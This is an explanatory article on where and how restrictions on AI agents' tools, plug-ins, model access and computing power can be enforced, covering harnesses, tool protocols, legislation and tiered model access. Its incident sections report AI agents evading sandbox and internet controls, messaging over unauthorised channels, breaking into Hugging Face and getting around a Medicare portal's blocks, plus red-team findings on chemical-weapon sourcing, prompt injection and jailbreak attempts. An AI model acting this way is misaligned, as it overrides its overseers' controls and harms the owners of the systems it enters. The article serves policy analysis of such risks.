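# Enforcing restrictions on AI tool use, plug-ins and API access

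## How AI systems use tools and where restrictions can be placed

Restrictions on AI tool use, plug-ins and API access are rules that limit what an AI system can do, who may use it, or how much computing power is available to it. Governments write some into law, such as the European Union's AI Act and the United States' requirement that firms get a licence before exporting certain advanced chips. AI companies set many others, for example when they refuse a customer an account, leave a feature out of a product or make a program wait for a person's approval. People disagree about whether such restrictions are wise, but much of the argument is about whether anyone can enforce them. That depends on how the systems work, especially on which company handles which information when an AI system takes an action.

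### From text to action

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Many current models also take in images and sound. The developer trains a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until it continues text in useful ways. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and powerful enough machines can run the model. Running the model does nothing beyond producing text. If a user asks a model to email a train time to a friend and the model is not connected to anything, it will draft the email but cannot send it. OpenAI explained in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), when it first connected its chatbot to outside services, that a language model by itself can only "emit text", and some other process has to follow any instructions in that text. Without such a process, the user becomes the model's "hands", as Granados (2026) puts it in *MCP 2026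 changes the rules*, and has to carry out the steps it lists.

AI models use tools through ordinary software that engineers call a harness. The harness sends text to the model, reads the output and, when the output has an agreed form, runs a matching piece of code. That code is a tool, and tool use means that a model's output causes a program to act, for example to search, run a calculation or send a message. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report for the United Nations University, defines the harness as the layer that sits between the model's output and any outside action, keeps a record from one run of the model to the next, and limits which actions go through. Liu separates the harness from the environment, which is the files, websites and databases the system acts on, and from the platform, which is the commercial channel through which customers get the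 product. Other sources define the term differently. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" only for the loop that calls the model, handles its tool calls and ends the run, and includes the instructions and tool descriptions under "scaffolding". Liu's broader definition is more useful for policy because it includes permissions.

An agent is a model that runs in such a loop with tools, so it can carry out a task in many steps. Lawyers tend to add a condition about supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes agents as systems that can pursue complex goals on their own with only limited human oversight. The amount of oversight depends largely on how someone has set up the harness.

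### A train time and an email

Suppose Ana asks an assistant app to "find the first train from York to Edinburgh after nine tomorrow, and email the time to Sam." A small company makes the app and runs the harness. It does not own a model, but pays a model provider for access to one through an application programming interface (API). An API lets one program send requests to another and receive answers. The model provider rents its machines from a cloud company. A rail company owns the timetable service, and an email company holds Ana's account.

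The harness first assembles one long text containing the app company's standing instructions, Ana's sentence, and a description of each available tool, with its name, what it does and what details it needs. Ana's app has two tools, find_trains and send_email. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, these descriptions enter the model's instructions as text, in a format the company has trained the model on, and customers pay for them as they do for any other input.

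The provider runs the model on this input. The model produces a short structured message, called a tool call, that names find_trains and fills in York, Edinburgh, tomorrow's date and nine o'clock. Nothing has happened yet on the railway's side, because the model "never runs anything on its own", according to *How tool use works*, the equivalent guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models.

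The app company's software, the harness, then executes the call. It checks the call against its rules, then sends a query to the timetable service with a key, a long password that identifies the app company as a customer. The service returns 09.32.

The harness now adds this answer to the text and sends everything to the provider again, including the tool descriptions, Ana's request and the earlier call. The second request has to include this history because the first one did not change the model's weights. This time the model outputs a call to send_email, with Sam's address and a sentence giving the time. The app company decides whether the harness shows Ana the draft and waits for her approval. The harness then passes the message to the email company, using the permission Ana gave when she linked her account. A confirmation comes back, the model writes a closing sentence with no tool call,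 and the loop ends. Longer tasks repeat the loop many more times, and every harness that Liu reviewed limits the number of rounds.

| Step | Model provider | App company (harness operator) | Rail and email companies (tool owners) | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Ana's sentence and the tool descriptions | The same text, and Ana's account | Nothing | Load on the machines it rents out |
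| First tool call | The call, as text | The call, as text | Nothing | Load |
| Execution | Nothing | The query and the answer | Rail company: the query and the key | Nothing new |
| Result returned | The timetable answer and all earlier text | The same | Nothing further | Load |
| Email | Sam's address, the message and, later, the confirmation | The same, and whether Ana approved | Email company: sender, recipient and message | Load |

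The table follows a general pattern that *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) describes. Whoever runs an AI system and serves it to users can in principle see all its inputs and outputs, though they may choose not to store them for privacy reasons. A tool's owner sees only the requests sent to its own service. The rail company doesn't know that Sam exists, and it can't tell that a model was involved unless somebody labels the query.

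The provider also sees only part of what happens when a tool is used. Anthropic notes that its model receives a tool's description and the result that the customer's software returns, but never the code in between. The provider can see that a tool is named send_email and that it returned "sent", but has to trust that both are accurate. Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search and a built-in code execution tool, on its own machines, where it can see what they do. But the company also says that customers' own tools account for the vast majority of tool-use traffic, so most tool actions happen where the provider cannot observe them.

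The cloud company records how much computing its customers use, which would not reveal an email to Sam. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) points out that cloud firms already collect usage data for billing and for managing their machines, and argues that they could probably tell from it whether a customer is training a model or running one.

All this assumes a hosted model, which runs only on machines its provider controls and which users reach over the internet. Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model. If Ana ran such a model and a harness on her own computer, the columns for the provider, the app company and the cloud company would be blank, but the rail company and the email company would see the same things as before.

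### How tools connect

Ana's app company wrote its own connection to the timetable, but often someone else has already done that work. A plug-in is a packaged connection between a model and an outside service. ChatGPT's original plug-in store held 1,038 of them when Yan, Ren and colleagues (2024) surveyed it for *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem*. To list a plug-in, a developer had to give OpenAI a file with its name, description, contact address and API details. OpenAI alone ran the store, and it closed the store to users in April 2024.

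Tool access has since developed without a single company running the store. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools. If the rail company publishes its timetable in this format, any app that follows the standard can use it without special code. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the specification, distinguishes the host, which is the application that contains the harness, from the servers that offer tools. Inside the host, a separate connector, called a client, handles each server. The full conversation stays with the host, and each server gets only what it needs for its own job. The design therefore deliberately keeps the rail company from knowing about Sam. This protects Ana's privacy, but it also leaves a tool's owner badly placed to judge what a request is for.

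The host is also responsible for enforcing permissions and consent, and the standard leaves much to the host's developer. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) says that there "should" always be a human who can deny a tool call, but reserves "must" for other duties, such as the server's duty to control access and check its inputs. The protocol does not verify that a human was present. A change in July 2026 made one kind of control easier. When a program calls a tool over the web, the tool's name now travels in a header, a sort of label on the outside of the request, so a gateway can authorise the call without reading the contents (Model Context Protocol maintainers, 2026). An employer could, for example, allow find_trains through its network and block send_email.

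Code execution complicates lists of permitted tools. The model writes a short program and the harness runs it. The program can do whatever its environment allows, so a single code-running tool may be able to do the same things as dozens of named tools. Banning send_email achieves little if a program can reach a mail server directly. The restriction then has to apply to the environment, as when OpenAI ran its first code interpreter in a sealed environment with no internet access.

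### Four places for a restriction

Imagine that somebody wanted to make sure that Ana's email never went out. There are four places at which they could act.

**Computing power and training.** An AI agent needs a capable model, so a government could stop a developer from training one, or a cloud company could refuse to rent out the computers. Heim and colleagues describe a scheme in which cloud firms withhold computing power for any training run above a set size until the developer proves that it has notified the government. They also list milder measures, such as slowing a customer's work or switching off one job. Developers can also train the model to refuse certain requests. Control over computing power is blunt because it affects every use of a model at once, including harmless ones such as drawing up timetables.

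**Access to the model.** The provider could refuse the app company an account, ask for proof of identity, offer it a weaker model, or use a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks some of them. These measures are possible because requests to a hosted model pass through the provider's machines. Once a developer releases the weights, others can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot apply these measures.

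The app company could leave send_email out of the harness, restrict it to Ana's own address, or require her approval each time. Liu divides the harness into eight layers, two of which are most relevant here. One covers which tools the model can call and with what credentials. The other covers when a proposed action is carried out, using lists of allowed and forbidden actions, approval steps and sealed environments. The harness allows finer distinctions than any other place where restrictions can be put. For example, it can let an agent read a mailbox but not send email. But whoever runs the harness controls these restrictions, so if Ana runs it, she is enforcing the rules on herself.

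Restrictions at this level also reduce what a system can do. In an early demonstration that Liu cites, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now long out of date, solved 48.1 per cent of a set of programming problems when used on its own and 95.1 per cent inside an iterative loop, with the same weights. A provider's judgement that a model is too weak to be dangerous can therefore turn out to be wrong once a customer builds a better system around it. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that model providers cannot fully foresee risks that arise only with a particular set of tools in a particular setting.

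**The system that the agent acts on** can enforce restrictions. The email company could reject the message, cap the number an account may send in an hour, or require proof that a human is present. Chan and colleagues propose that owners of tools and websites ask for an agent identifier, a label on each request showing that an agent sent it and perhaps on whose behalf, and turn away agents that lack one. A bank might accept only agents from companies it trusts. This is the only place where a restriction works the same way whether Ana uses a hosted model or her own copy. Chan and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses. An agent can skip the API and pass as a human visitor on the ordinary website. And if the most useful services admit only agents from approved companies, users will feel pressure to deal with those companies, whatever their practices.

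### Four tests of enforceability

A rule placed at any of these points can be sensible and still fail in practice. For example, a modest rule might bar agents from sending an email until a person has approved it. Four tests show where this rule would work.

Only the app company can see a breach, because it knows whether Ana clicked "approve". The email company sees an ordinary message from an ordinary account, and the model provider sees the tool call but cannot tell whether a click followed. Gardhouse and colleagues identify three ways authorities under the EU's AI Act learn of breaches: mandatory company reports, alerts from outsiders, and their own investigations. Each works only if somebody has kept a record. Developers can build agents to log everything they do, as Kolt (2025) observes in *Governing AI Agents*, which should make agents easier to supervise than people. Kolt nevertheless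 finds that visibility remains limited, partly because agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring.

An error in tool use can be hard to trace to one company. If the travel assistant's email reaches the wrong Sam, the model may have produced a wrong address, an address-book tool may have returned an old one, or the harness may have skipped the approval step. Each possibility points to a different company, and each company holds a different part of the evidence. The AI Act similarly splits responsibility among the provider of the model, the provider of the system built on it, and the "deployer", who uses that system under its own authority. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which a travel assistant would probably not be, the system's provider has to make human oversight possible. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the deployer has only minimal duties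 to put those oversight measures into practice. Tracing can also fail because basic documents are unavailable. Yan and colleagues found that 271 of the 1,038 ChatGPT plug-ins gave links to legal documents that did not open, in a store where one company set the conditions of entry.

Restrictions are easier to enforce when there are few parties to supervise. This favours controls on computing power, because a handful of cloud companies dominate the market. Harnesses are harder to supervise. In Liu's comparison of current systems, ten have open-source licences, which let anyone copy and alter the code, and four are closed. Developers download the main software kits for the Model Context Protocol close to half a billion times a month. That figure greatly overstates the number of people involved, because automated systems fetch the same kit repeatedly, but there are still too many users for any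 inspectorate to visit even a small fraction of them. Websites and online services are even more numerous, though a regulator could concentrate on the sensitive ones. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals.

Penalties for breaking restrictions on AI do not reach everyone. The AI Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the European market, wherever they are based. But the European Commission depends on national authorities for coercive measures on their territory, and neither can do much to a firm with no assets or customers in Europe. The other common penalty is loss of service. A cloud company can cut off a customer that breaks the rules, but only from its own machines. Heim and colleagues warn that developers could split their work among several providers to stay below the limits, so they want providers to report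 in a standard form. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home has no account to close and can only be penalized under ordinary law for the harm they do.

The email rule would meet these tests fairly well if lawmakers applied it to a few large app companies, but poorly if they applied it to everyone who can write a harness.

### Four positions

Views on where restrictions should fall divide roughly into four groups. Some people would limit what agents may do, through the harness and its tools. Others would limit who may use the strongest models, with identity checks and different levels of access for different customers. A third group wants to limit computing power and slow the development of AI. The fourth would keep models widely available and rely on legal liability for harm and on better defences in the systems that agents act upon. The groups differ in their values and also disagree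 on some factual questions: whether anyone can withhold tools from a model that people can already use, whether providers can tell who their users are, how long a restriction lasts before open-weight models catch up, and whether outsiders could verify a slow-down.

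## The case for limiting what AI agents may do

People who favour limiting what AI agents may do argue that much of the harm an AI system can cause depends on what it is connected to, and that removing a connection, or requiring a person to approve its use, leaves the harmless uses intact. For example, without its email tool, the worst Ana's travel assistant can do is show her a bad draft.

### Scope of action

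The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, gave an early statement of this view. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that whether an AI system can do major harm depends on four factors that governments can influence: who has access to the system, whether it pursues the goals its operators intended, how much raw intellectual power it has, and its "scope of actions". He used this last term to mean the system's ability to affect people and the world, set against society's ability to prevent or limit the damage. A system that controls powerful weapons, for example, can do far more damage than one that controls a building's heating.

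There is reason to restrict AI agents now rather than wait for better-behaved models. Bengio compared giving an AI system a goal to writing a contract. No contract can list every circumstance, so the other party can follow its wording while defeating its purpose, and people tend to fix a loophole only after someone has used it. If there will always be unknown loopholes, it makes sense to limit the harm any one of them can cause. Restricting an agent's actions does this without requiring anyone to know the model's actual goal.

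In his testimony, Bengio asked governments to restrict how far highly capable systems can act through the internet or specialised tools. He also asked for many other measures, including licences for people with access to such systems and a register of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The testimony therefore offers little support for relying on tool limits alone. Bengio also described two facts that make such limits harder to apply. First, an AI system can act through people, for example by hiring someone who does not know what the job is for, and no list of tools covers conversation. Second, a program called AutoGPT had already shown how easily a user could turn a chatbot into something that acts online without human involvement, which is a problem for any limit that the user's own software has to enforce.

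### Degrees of autonomy

Bengio was concerned with how far a system can reach, while Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) were more concerned with how much it decides for itself. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, the four researchers, all at the AI company Hugging Face, sort systems into five levels. At the first level, the program only displays the model's text. At the second, the model's answer determines which path the program takes among those a programmer has laid out. At the third, the model chooses a tool and fills in the details, as when it names find_trains and supplies York and Edinburgh. At the fourth, it also decides what to do next and when to stop, as Ana's assistant does. At the fifth, the model writes new code and the program runs it.

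Mitchell and colleagues argue against going to the fifth level, where the model writes its own code. Up to the fourth level, developers decide what code exists, so they can rule out whole categories of problems in advance, for instance by blocking contact with third parties. To do the same at the fifth level, they would have to foresee every program the model might write.

To support this, the researchers examined how handing over more control to AI agents affects 14 values, including privacy, safety, efficiency and truthfulness. They found that benefits and risks grow together for some values, such as efficiency, but that mainly the risks grow for privacy, safety and security. An agent that can pay for shopping from a bank account can also empty the account. Steps that look safe individually may be harmful in combination, so approving each one separately may not be enough. Their historical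 example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and only people comparing different warning systems found the mistake.

Mitchell and colleagues argue from cases, using product marketing, industry surveys, news reports and earlier research. They did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm. They also define a fully autonomous agent in two ways. In the text, it writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints", but in their table of levels, any system that creates and runs new code qualifies. The sealed code interpreter that OpenAI offered in 2023 was fully autonomous under the table's definition but not the text's. Only the text's narrower definition could serve as a rule today, because a ban on every model that writes and runs code would cover many ordinary programming assistants.

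Defenders of full autonomy reply that it could help scientists understand human intelligence, offset human error, or help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that none of this requires people to give up all control. But their own analysis also holds that agents become more helpful as they need less guidance, which raises a harder objection. Every limit therefore removes something customers want, and the first company to drop a limit may gain from doing so.

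### The plug-in launch of 2023

OpenAI launched plug-ins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023, before Bengio testified. Ahead of the launch, red-teamers, people whom a company asks to attack its own product, had looked for ways plug-ins could go wrong. OpenAI reported that without safeguards a plug-in could send fraudulent emails and spam, bypass the model's safety restrictions, misuse the information it received or carry out prompt injection, in which a model mistakes text from an outside source for an instruction.

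The company responded by limiting what plug-ins could do and how fast they spread. Twelve outside companies, including Expedia, Instacart and Slack, supplied the first ones. OpenAI gave access to a small number of developers and paying subscribers from a waiting list, and users chose which plug-ins to switch on. OpenAI's own browsing plug-in could fetch pages but not submit forms, so it might have looked up Ana's train but could not have bought her a ticket. It identified itself to websites and obeyed robots.txt, a file listing the pages a site's owner wants automated visitors to leave alone.

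Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the about 50 outside testers of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for the *Financial Times* article *OpenAI's red team*. Some remained uneasy, and they shared a worry about connecting models to outside sources. Andrew White, a chemical engineer, had given the model access to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. It suggested a compound that could serve as a chemical weapon and then found somewhere to have it made. OpenAI used the finding to block such results before release. White's test is good evidence for the scope-of-action argument, because the directory let the model go beyond suggesting a dangerous compound to finding a way to obtain it.

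José Hernández-Orallo, another tester, pointed out that the model was "frozen" and learned nothing new, and asked what would happen once it had internet access. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wanted much stronger safety tests before anyone allowed that. Heather Frase of Georgetown University expected systems to behave differently in real use than in tests, and called for a public ledger of incidents.

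The restrictions of 2023 were business decisions that companies could reverse without anyone's approval, and they did not last long. OpenAI closed the plug-in store in 2024, and under the open standards it had predicted at the launch, such as the Model Context Protocol, no single company can turn a tool away. In early 2025 Mitchell and colleagues wrote that technology companies were still holding back agents able to make purchases on their own. By mid-2026 a US senator was drafting rules for agents that shop.

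### How a hosted product holds an agent back

The simplest control is an allowlist, which means the harness runs a tool call only if the tool is on a list. Least privilege means giving each tool only the access its job requires, so an assistant that checks Ana's calendar may read entries but not delete them. The app company enforces both, unless the calendar service issues a read-only key, in which case the service refuses deletions whatever the harness does. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) advises companies to list every tool, credential and network connection their agents have and then apply least privilege. The drawback for users is that the agent stops when a task needs something nobody foresaw, and Ana has to grant another permission or do the job herself.

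Isolation means running model-written code in a sandbox, a sealed environment like the one OpenAI gave its first code interpreter. Whoever operates the sandbox enforces the limit. This is the model provider for built-in tools and the app company for its own tools. OpenAI also capped the resources each session could use, and it acknowledged that keeping the sandbox offline made the tool less useful. An offline program cannot fetch today's timetable, for example.

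An operator can limit network access without cutting it off, by letting code reach only a few named addresses or letting a browser read pages but send nothing. Reading is still risky because a page may contain text that the model treats as an instruction. OpenAI said its read-only browser reduced the dangers but did not remove them.

Human confirmation, which the app company has to build into the harness, takes up Ana's time and attention, and it offers less protection when she checks less carefully. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people are more likely to trust a system wrongly when it is right most of the time, and an assistant that has sent fifty correct emails fits that description. Confirmation also scales badly, because one person can check one agent's emails but can hardly check the work of several hundred agents running at once.

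Whoever runs the store is responsible for reviewing plug-ins before users can install them. This review means users get fewer tools and get them later. Where there is no store, an app company or an employer can review plug-ins at its own expense or skip the review.

An experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues recount shows the value of these controls. Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine, setting prices and ordering stock. The model sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. An improved version did better at Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The model's judgement was still poor, but the damage was small because it controlled only a vending machine. Requiring a person to approve each order would also have prevented the fish purchase, but it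 would have defeated the purpose of the experiment, which was to see whether the model could run the shop by itself.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models and data. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and found that roughly 700 agents had attacked the company over six days and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Earlier reports had mentioned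 one or two agents.

*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and that OpenAI came forward on 21 July. OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off for the test. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

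On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending requested data from a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The portal blocked some of its requests. The agent "found a way around those blocks", as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese put it in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and reached files that were not public. OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the government on 10 September. The government's own systems had missed it, and Albanese said investigators would look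 into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Supporters of limits can read all this as confirmation. OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and promised more isolated sandboxes, tighter internet access and closer monitoring of what its models are reasoning about. The Medicare case even shows separation at work. The portal stood apart from the main Medicare system and held nothing very sensitive, so an agent that got in found little. (Nobody has shown that it tried to go further.)

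The less comfortable reading is that limits already existed and failed. OpenAI knows its models better than any customer does and had strong reasons to contain them, yet it lost control of hundreds of agents. In Australia, the website itself refused access, which should work whatever model or harness the visitor uses, but the agent got past that too. Only three years earlier, OpenAI had built a browser that stayed off a site if the owner asked it to.

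Sandboxes and login pages are software and have flaws, so they protect less as agents get better at finding those flaws. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. Limits that withhold something the agent needs, such as a payment card or a password, should stay effective longer than limits that only block it, but they also fail if the agent can find a substitute elsewhere.

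The incidents are limited evidence because they are only the failures that became public, and no one has published a count of the times similar limits held. The Hugging Face attack also happened under reduced safeguards, so it is better evidence about how companies test their models than about the products they sell. It does not show that allowlists and sandboxes are useless in an ordinary travel app. The incidents are much stronger evidence against leaving the developer as the only judge of whether its limits work. In one case the victim went public before the developer had identified itself, and in the other neither side noticed for weeks.

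That suggests a need for outside checks and a duty to report. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told *The Straits Times* that tests should examine the methods an agent uses as well as whether it completes its task. An agent that returns the right spending figure after breaking into a portal would pass a test that checked only the figure. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who instead believes that safety will come from open collaboration and from giving every defender access to AI.

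### Turning limits into law

The European Union's AI Act already covers most agents, since they meet its broad definition of an AI system, but Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most of its substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its maker intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as the administration of justice or access to education. An agent that looks up health statistics would probably not be high-risk, regardless of how it found them.

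Lawmakers wrote the Act for products that stay the same after sale. Gardhouse and colleagues find that it rests on three assumptions: that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company in the chain has a distinct role. Agents fit all three poorly. Suppose a school takes a general office assistant, connects it to its admissions records and asks it to rank applicants. The model and the harness are unchanged, but the new connection has moved the system into an area the Act lists as high-risk, and the company that built it may never find out.

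The Act has more control over the models that agents run on. Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must identify and reduce that risk, and a voluntary code of practice sets out extensive measures against misuse and cyberattack. The EU therefore regulates the most powerful agents partly through their models, even though much of the danger comes from the tools. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, and Gardhouse and colleagues fear this split could delay action when an agent causes trouble. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but in June 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties, including the human oversight required of high-risk agents, to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

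In September 2026, US Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for organisations that have AI agents on their networks. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), published by Gottheimer's office, the standards would explain how to keep a continuous inventory of agents, verify who built and operates each one, watch for behaviour outside approved limits, and cut off an agent's access at any time.

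These four steps fit the failures of 2026 fairly well, because they let the organisation whose systems are at stake detect and stop an agent. The weak point is that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, according to Sabin's *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), although companies bidding for federal contracts would face pressure to adopt them. Sabin also reports that NIST would have a year after enactment to write them. Gottheimer, quoted in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), compares the bill to a driver's licence for every agent, but driver's licences work because the police can stop a driver who has none. An agent that looks like any other visitor to a public website would not appear in the site owner's inventory unless the owner could recognise it.

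Lawler offers the bill as an alternative to slowing AI down, arguing that a pause would not help a hospital find out which agents are already on its network. That is true, but an inventory of those agents would not stop a developer from training a more capable one.

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, has taken a different approach in the AI AGENT Act, introduced on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would restrict the agents that consumers use for shopping, posting and managing accounts, but it would also require large online platforms to admit a user's chosen agent on the same terms as the user. In return, the company behind the agent would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and accept duties that customers could not waive. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, these include protecting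 users' data, following their instructions, avoiding self-dealing and keeping records that an auditor can check in real time. The FTC could remove a company that broke the rules from the register and seek penalties calculated per user.

A registry of this kind passes several tests of enforceability that the Stop Rogue AI Act struggles with. The platform checks each agent before granting access, and the agent's maker can be identified, located and hurt by losing that access. But the registry works only for agents that submit to the check. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the registry bill does not address an agent that operates the user's own browser and so appears to the platform as the user. The firm also asks whether compulsory access would give attackers more ways in, and points out that the bill does not settle who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions. The registry would not have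 covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face or the one that entered the Medicare portal, because none of them was a shopping assistant.

A companion bill, the Secure AI Development Act, more directly addresses what happened in July. It would create a secure environment where the most advanced models must be tested before deployment, according to Senator Mark Warner's office (*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda*, 2026). It would also set up an incident-reporting system modelled on aviation's, much as Frase suggested in 2023. Reporting would be voluntary, however, so a company in OpenAI's position could still wait weeks before telling a foreign government about a breach.

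The AI AGENT Act went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Progress on AI bills has been slow. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, as of mid-September, none of the eleven, which form a separate package, had reached the House floor. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold majorities in both chambers. Even so, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* how incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because they want to keep the subject in their own committees.

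## The case for limiting who may use the strongest models

Because whoever runs the harness can lift a limit on an agent's tools, some people want to control who can use the strongest models at all. The provider of a hosted model can watch how customers use it, change the safeguards when they prove wrong, and stop serving a customer who causes harm. A developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up all of these powers.

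### Structured access

Shevlane (2022) named this approach in *Structured Access*. Structured access means controlling how users interact with an AI system, both to prevent harmful use and to stop users from escaping the controls by modifying or copying the system. Shevlane compared it to laboratories that print DNA to order, which have to screen their orders because the same service that helps a medical researcher could help somebody build a biological weapon.

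Model weights are both information and a tool, and a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. AI researchers worried about misuse had mostly debated which findings, code and models to publish. Shevlane thought they would never find a level of disclosure that allowed only good uses, because users end up knowing either too little to run the system or enough to do whatever they like with it. Microsoft researchers had tried a compromise with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text. They published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to make it talk. Users couldn't run the chatbot without that code, but those who found a substitute online could use it however they liked.

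A developer also cannot take back published information after learning that it is dangerous, and the first recipients can pass it on to anyone.

By then OpenAI had tried both approaches. In 2019 it released the smaller versions of its GPT-2 model first, hoping they would be less useful for writing fake news. Shevlane did not count this as structured access, since the smaller models were worse at everything and users could modify them freely. With GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI kept the weights and sold access through an API. It sorted uses into those it considered safe, those it banned and those it would judge case by case. A chatbot that answered only mathematics questions was probably acceptable, but OpenAI did not want customers building open-ended ones. By the end of 2022 it was itself offering the public an open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT. A provider that hosts its model can loosen or tighten its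 restrictions in this way.

Shevlane also suggested tiered access, which gives different kinds of users different capabilities. This was a minor point in 2022, when providers mainly vetted the applications customers wanted to build. By 2026 it had become the main way of releasing models that can do serious damage.

### One model in two forms

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It gave the model only to organisations that defend computer systems or maintain critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. By early June the programme had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

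On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on sale to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to the Glasswing partners.

Suppose the company behind Ana's app switches to Fable 5. The model still answers her request for a train time as usual. But if one of the company's programmers asks it to look for security holes in the app's login page, a safety classifier is likely to stop it from answering. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and the programmer is told about the switch. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on another's answers).

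The fallback makes a mistaken block less harmful, because the programmer still gets an answer, often a good one. It protects the public only as long as the weaker model cannot do the dangerous task.

Anthropic reported that the safeguards activated in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and that in all other sessions Fable 5 performed as well as Mythos 5. The rate varied widely between users. At launch Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to a weaker model, so a virologist would have been using that model constantly, while a travel company would almost never have used it.

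Access can also vary by subject. Anthropic planned to let a small number of life scientists use Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards still on, so a vaccine researcher in the programme would not also gain access to its hacking capabilities.

The most contentious change for business customers was that Anthropic began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic that came through other companies' platforms. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. The company wanted the records because some attacks are spread over many requests that each look harmless.

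Monitoring matters because the classifiers are imperfect. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic said that it probably could not rule such methods out, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale. The best argument for keeping weights private is that the provider of a hosted model can tolerate some failures if it notices and repairs them quickly, whereas the safeguards on a published model have to be right on the day of release.

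### Choosing a threshold

Anthropic knew that it would block harmless requests. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, called the company "deliberately more conservative" at launch in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block a band of requests it considers probably benign, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls this band a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

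An example shows the drawback of a safety margin. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 requests about computer security in a day, 100 of them from people planning an attack. A classifier scores each request's danger from 0 to 100, and the provider blocks every request above a threshold it chooses.

| Provider blocks scores above | Misuse blocked | Misuse missed | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
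| 80 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 50 | 95 | 5 | 600 |
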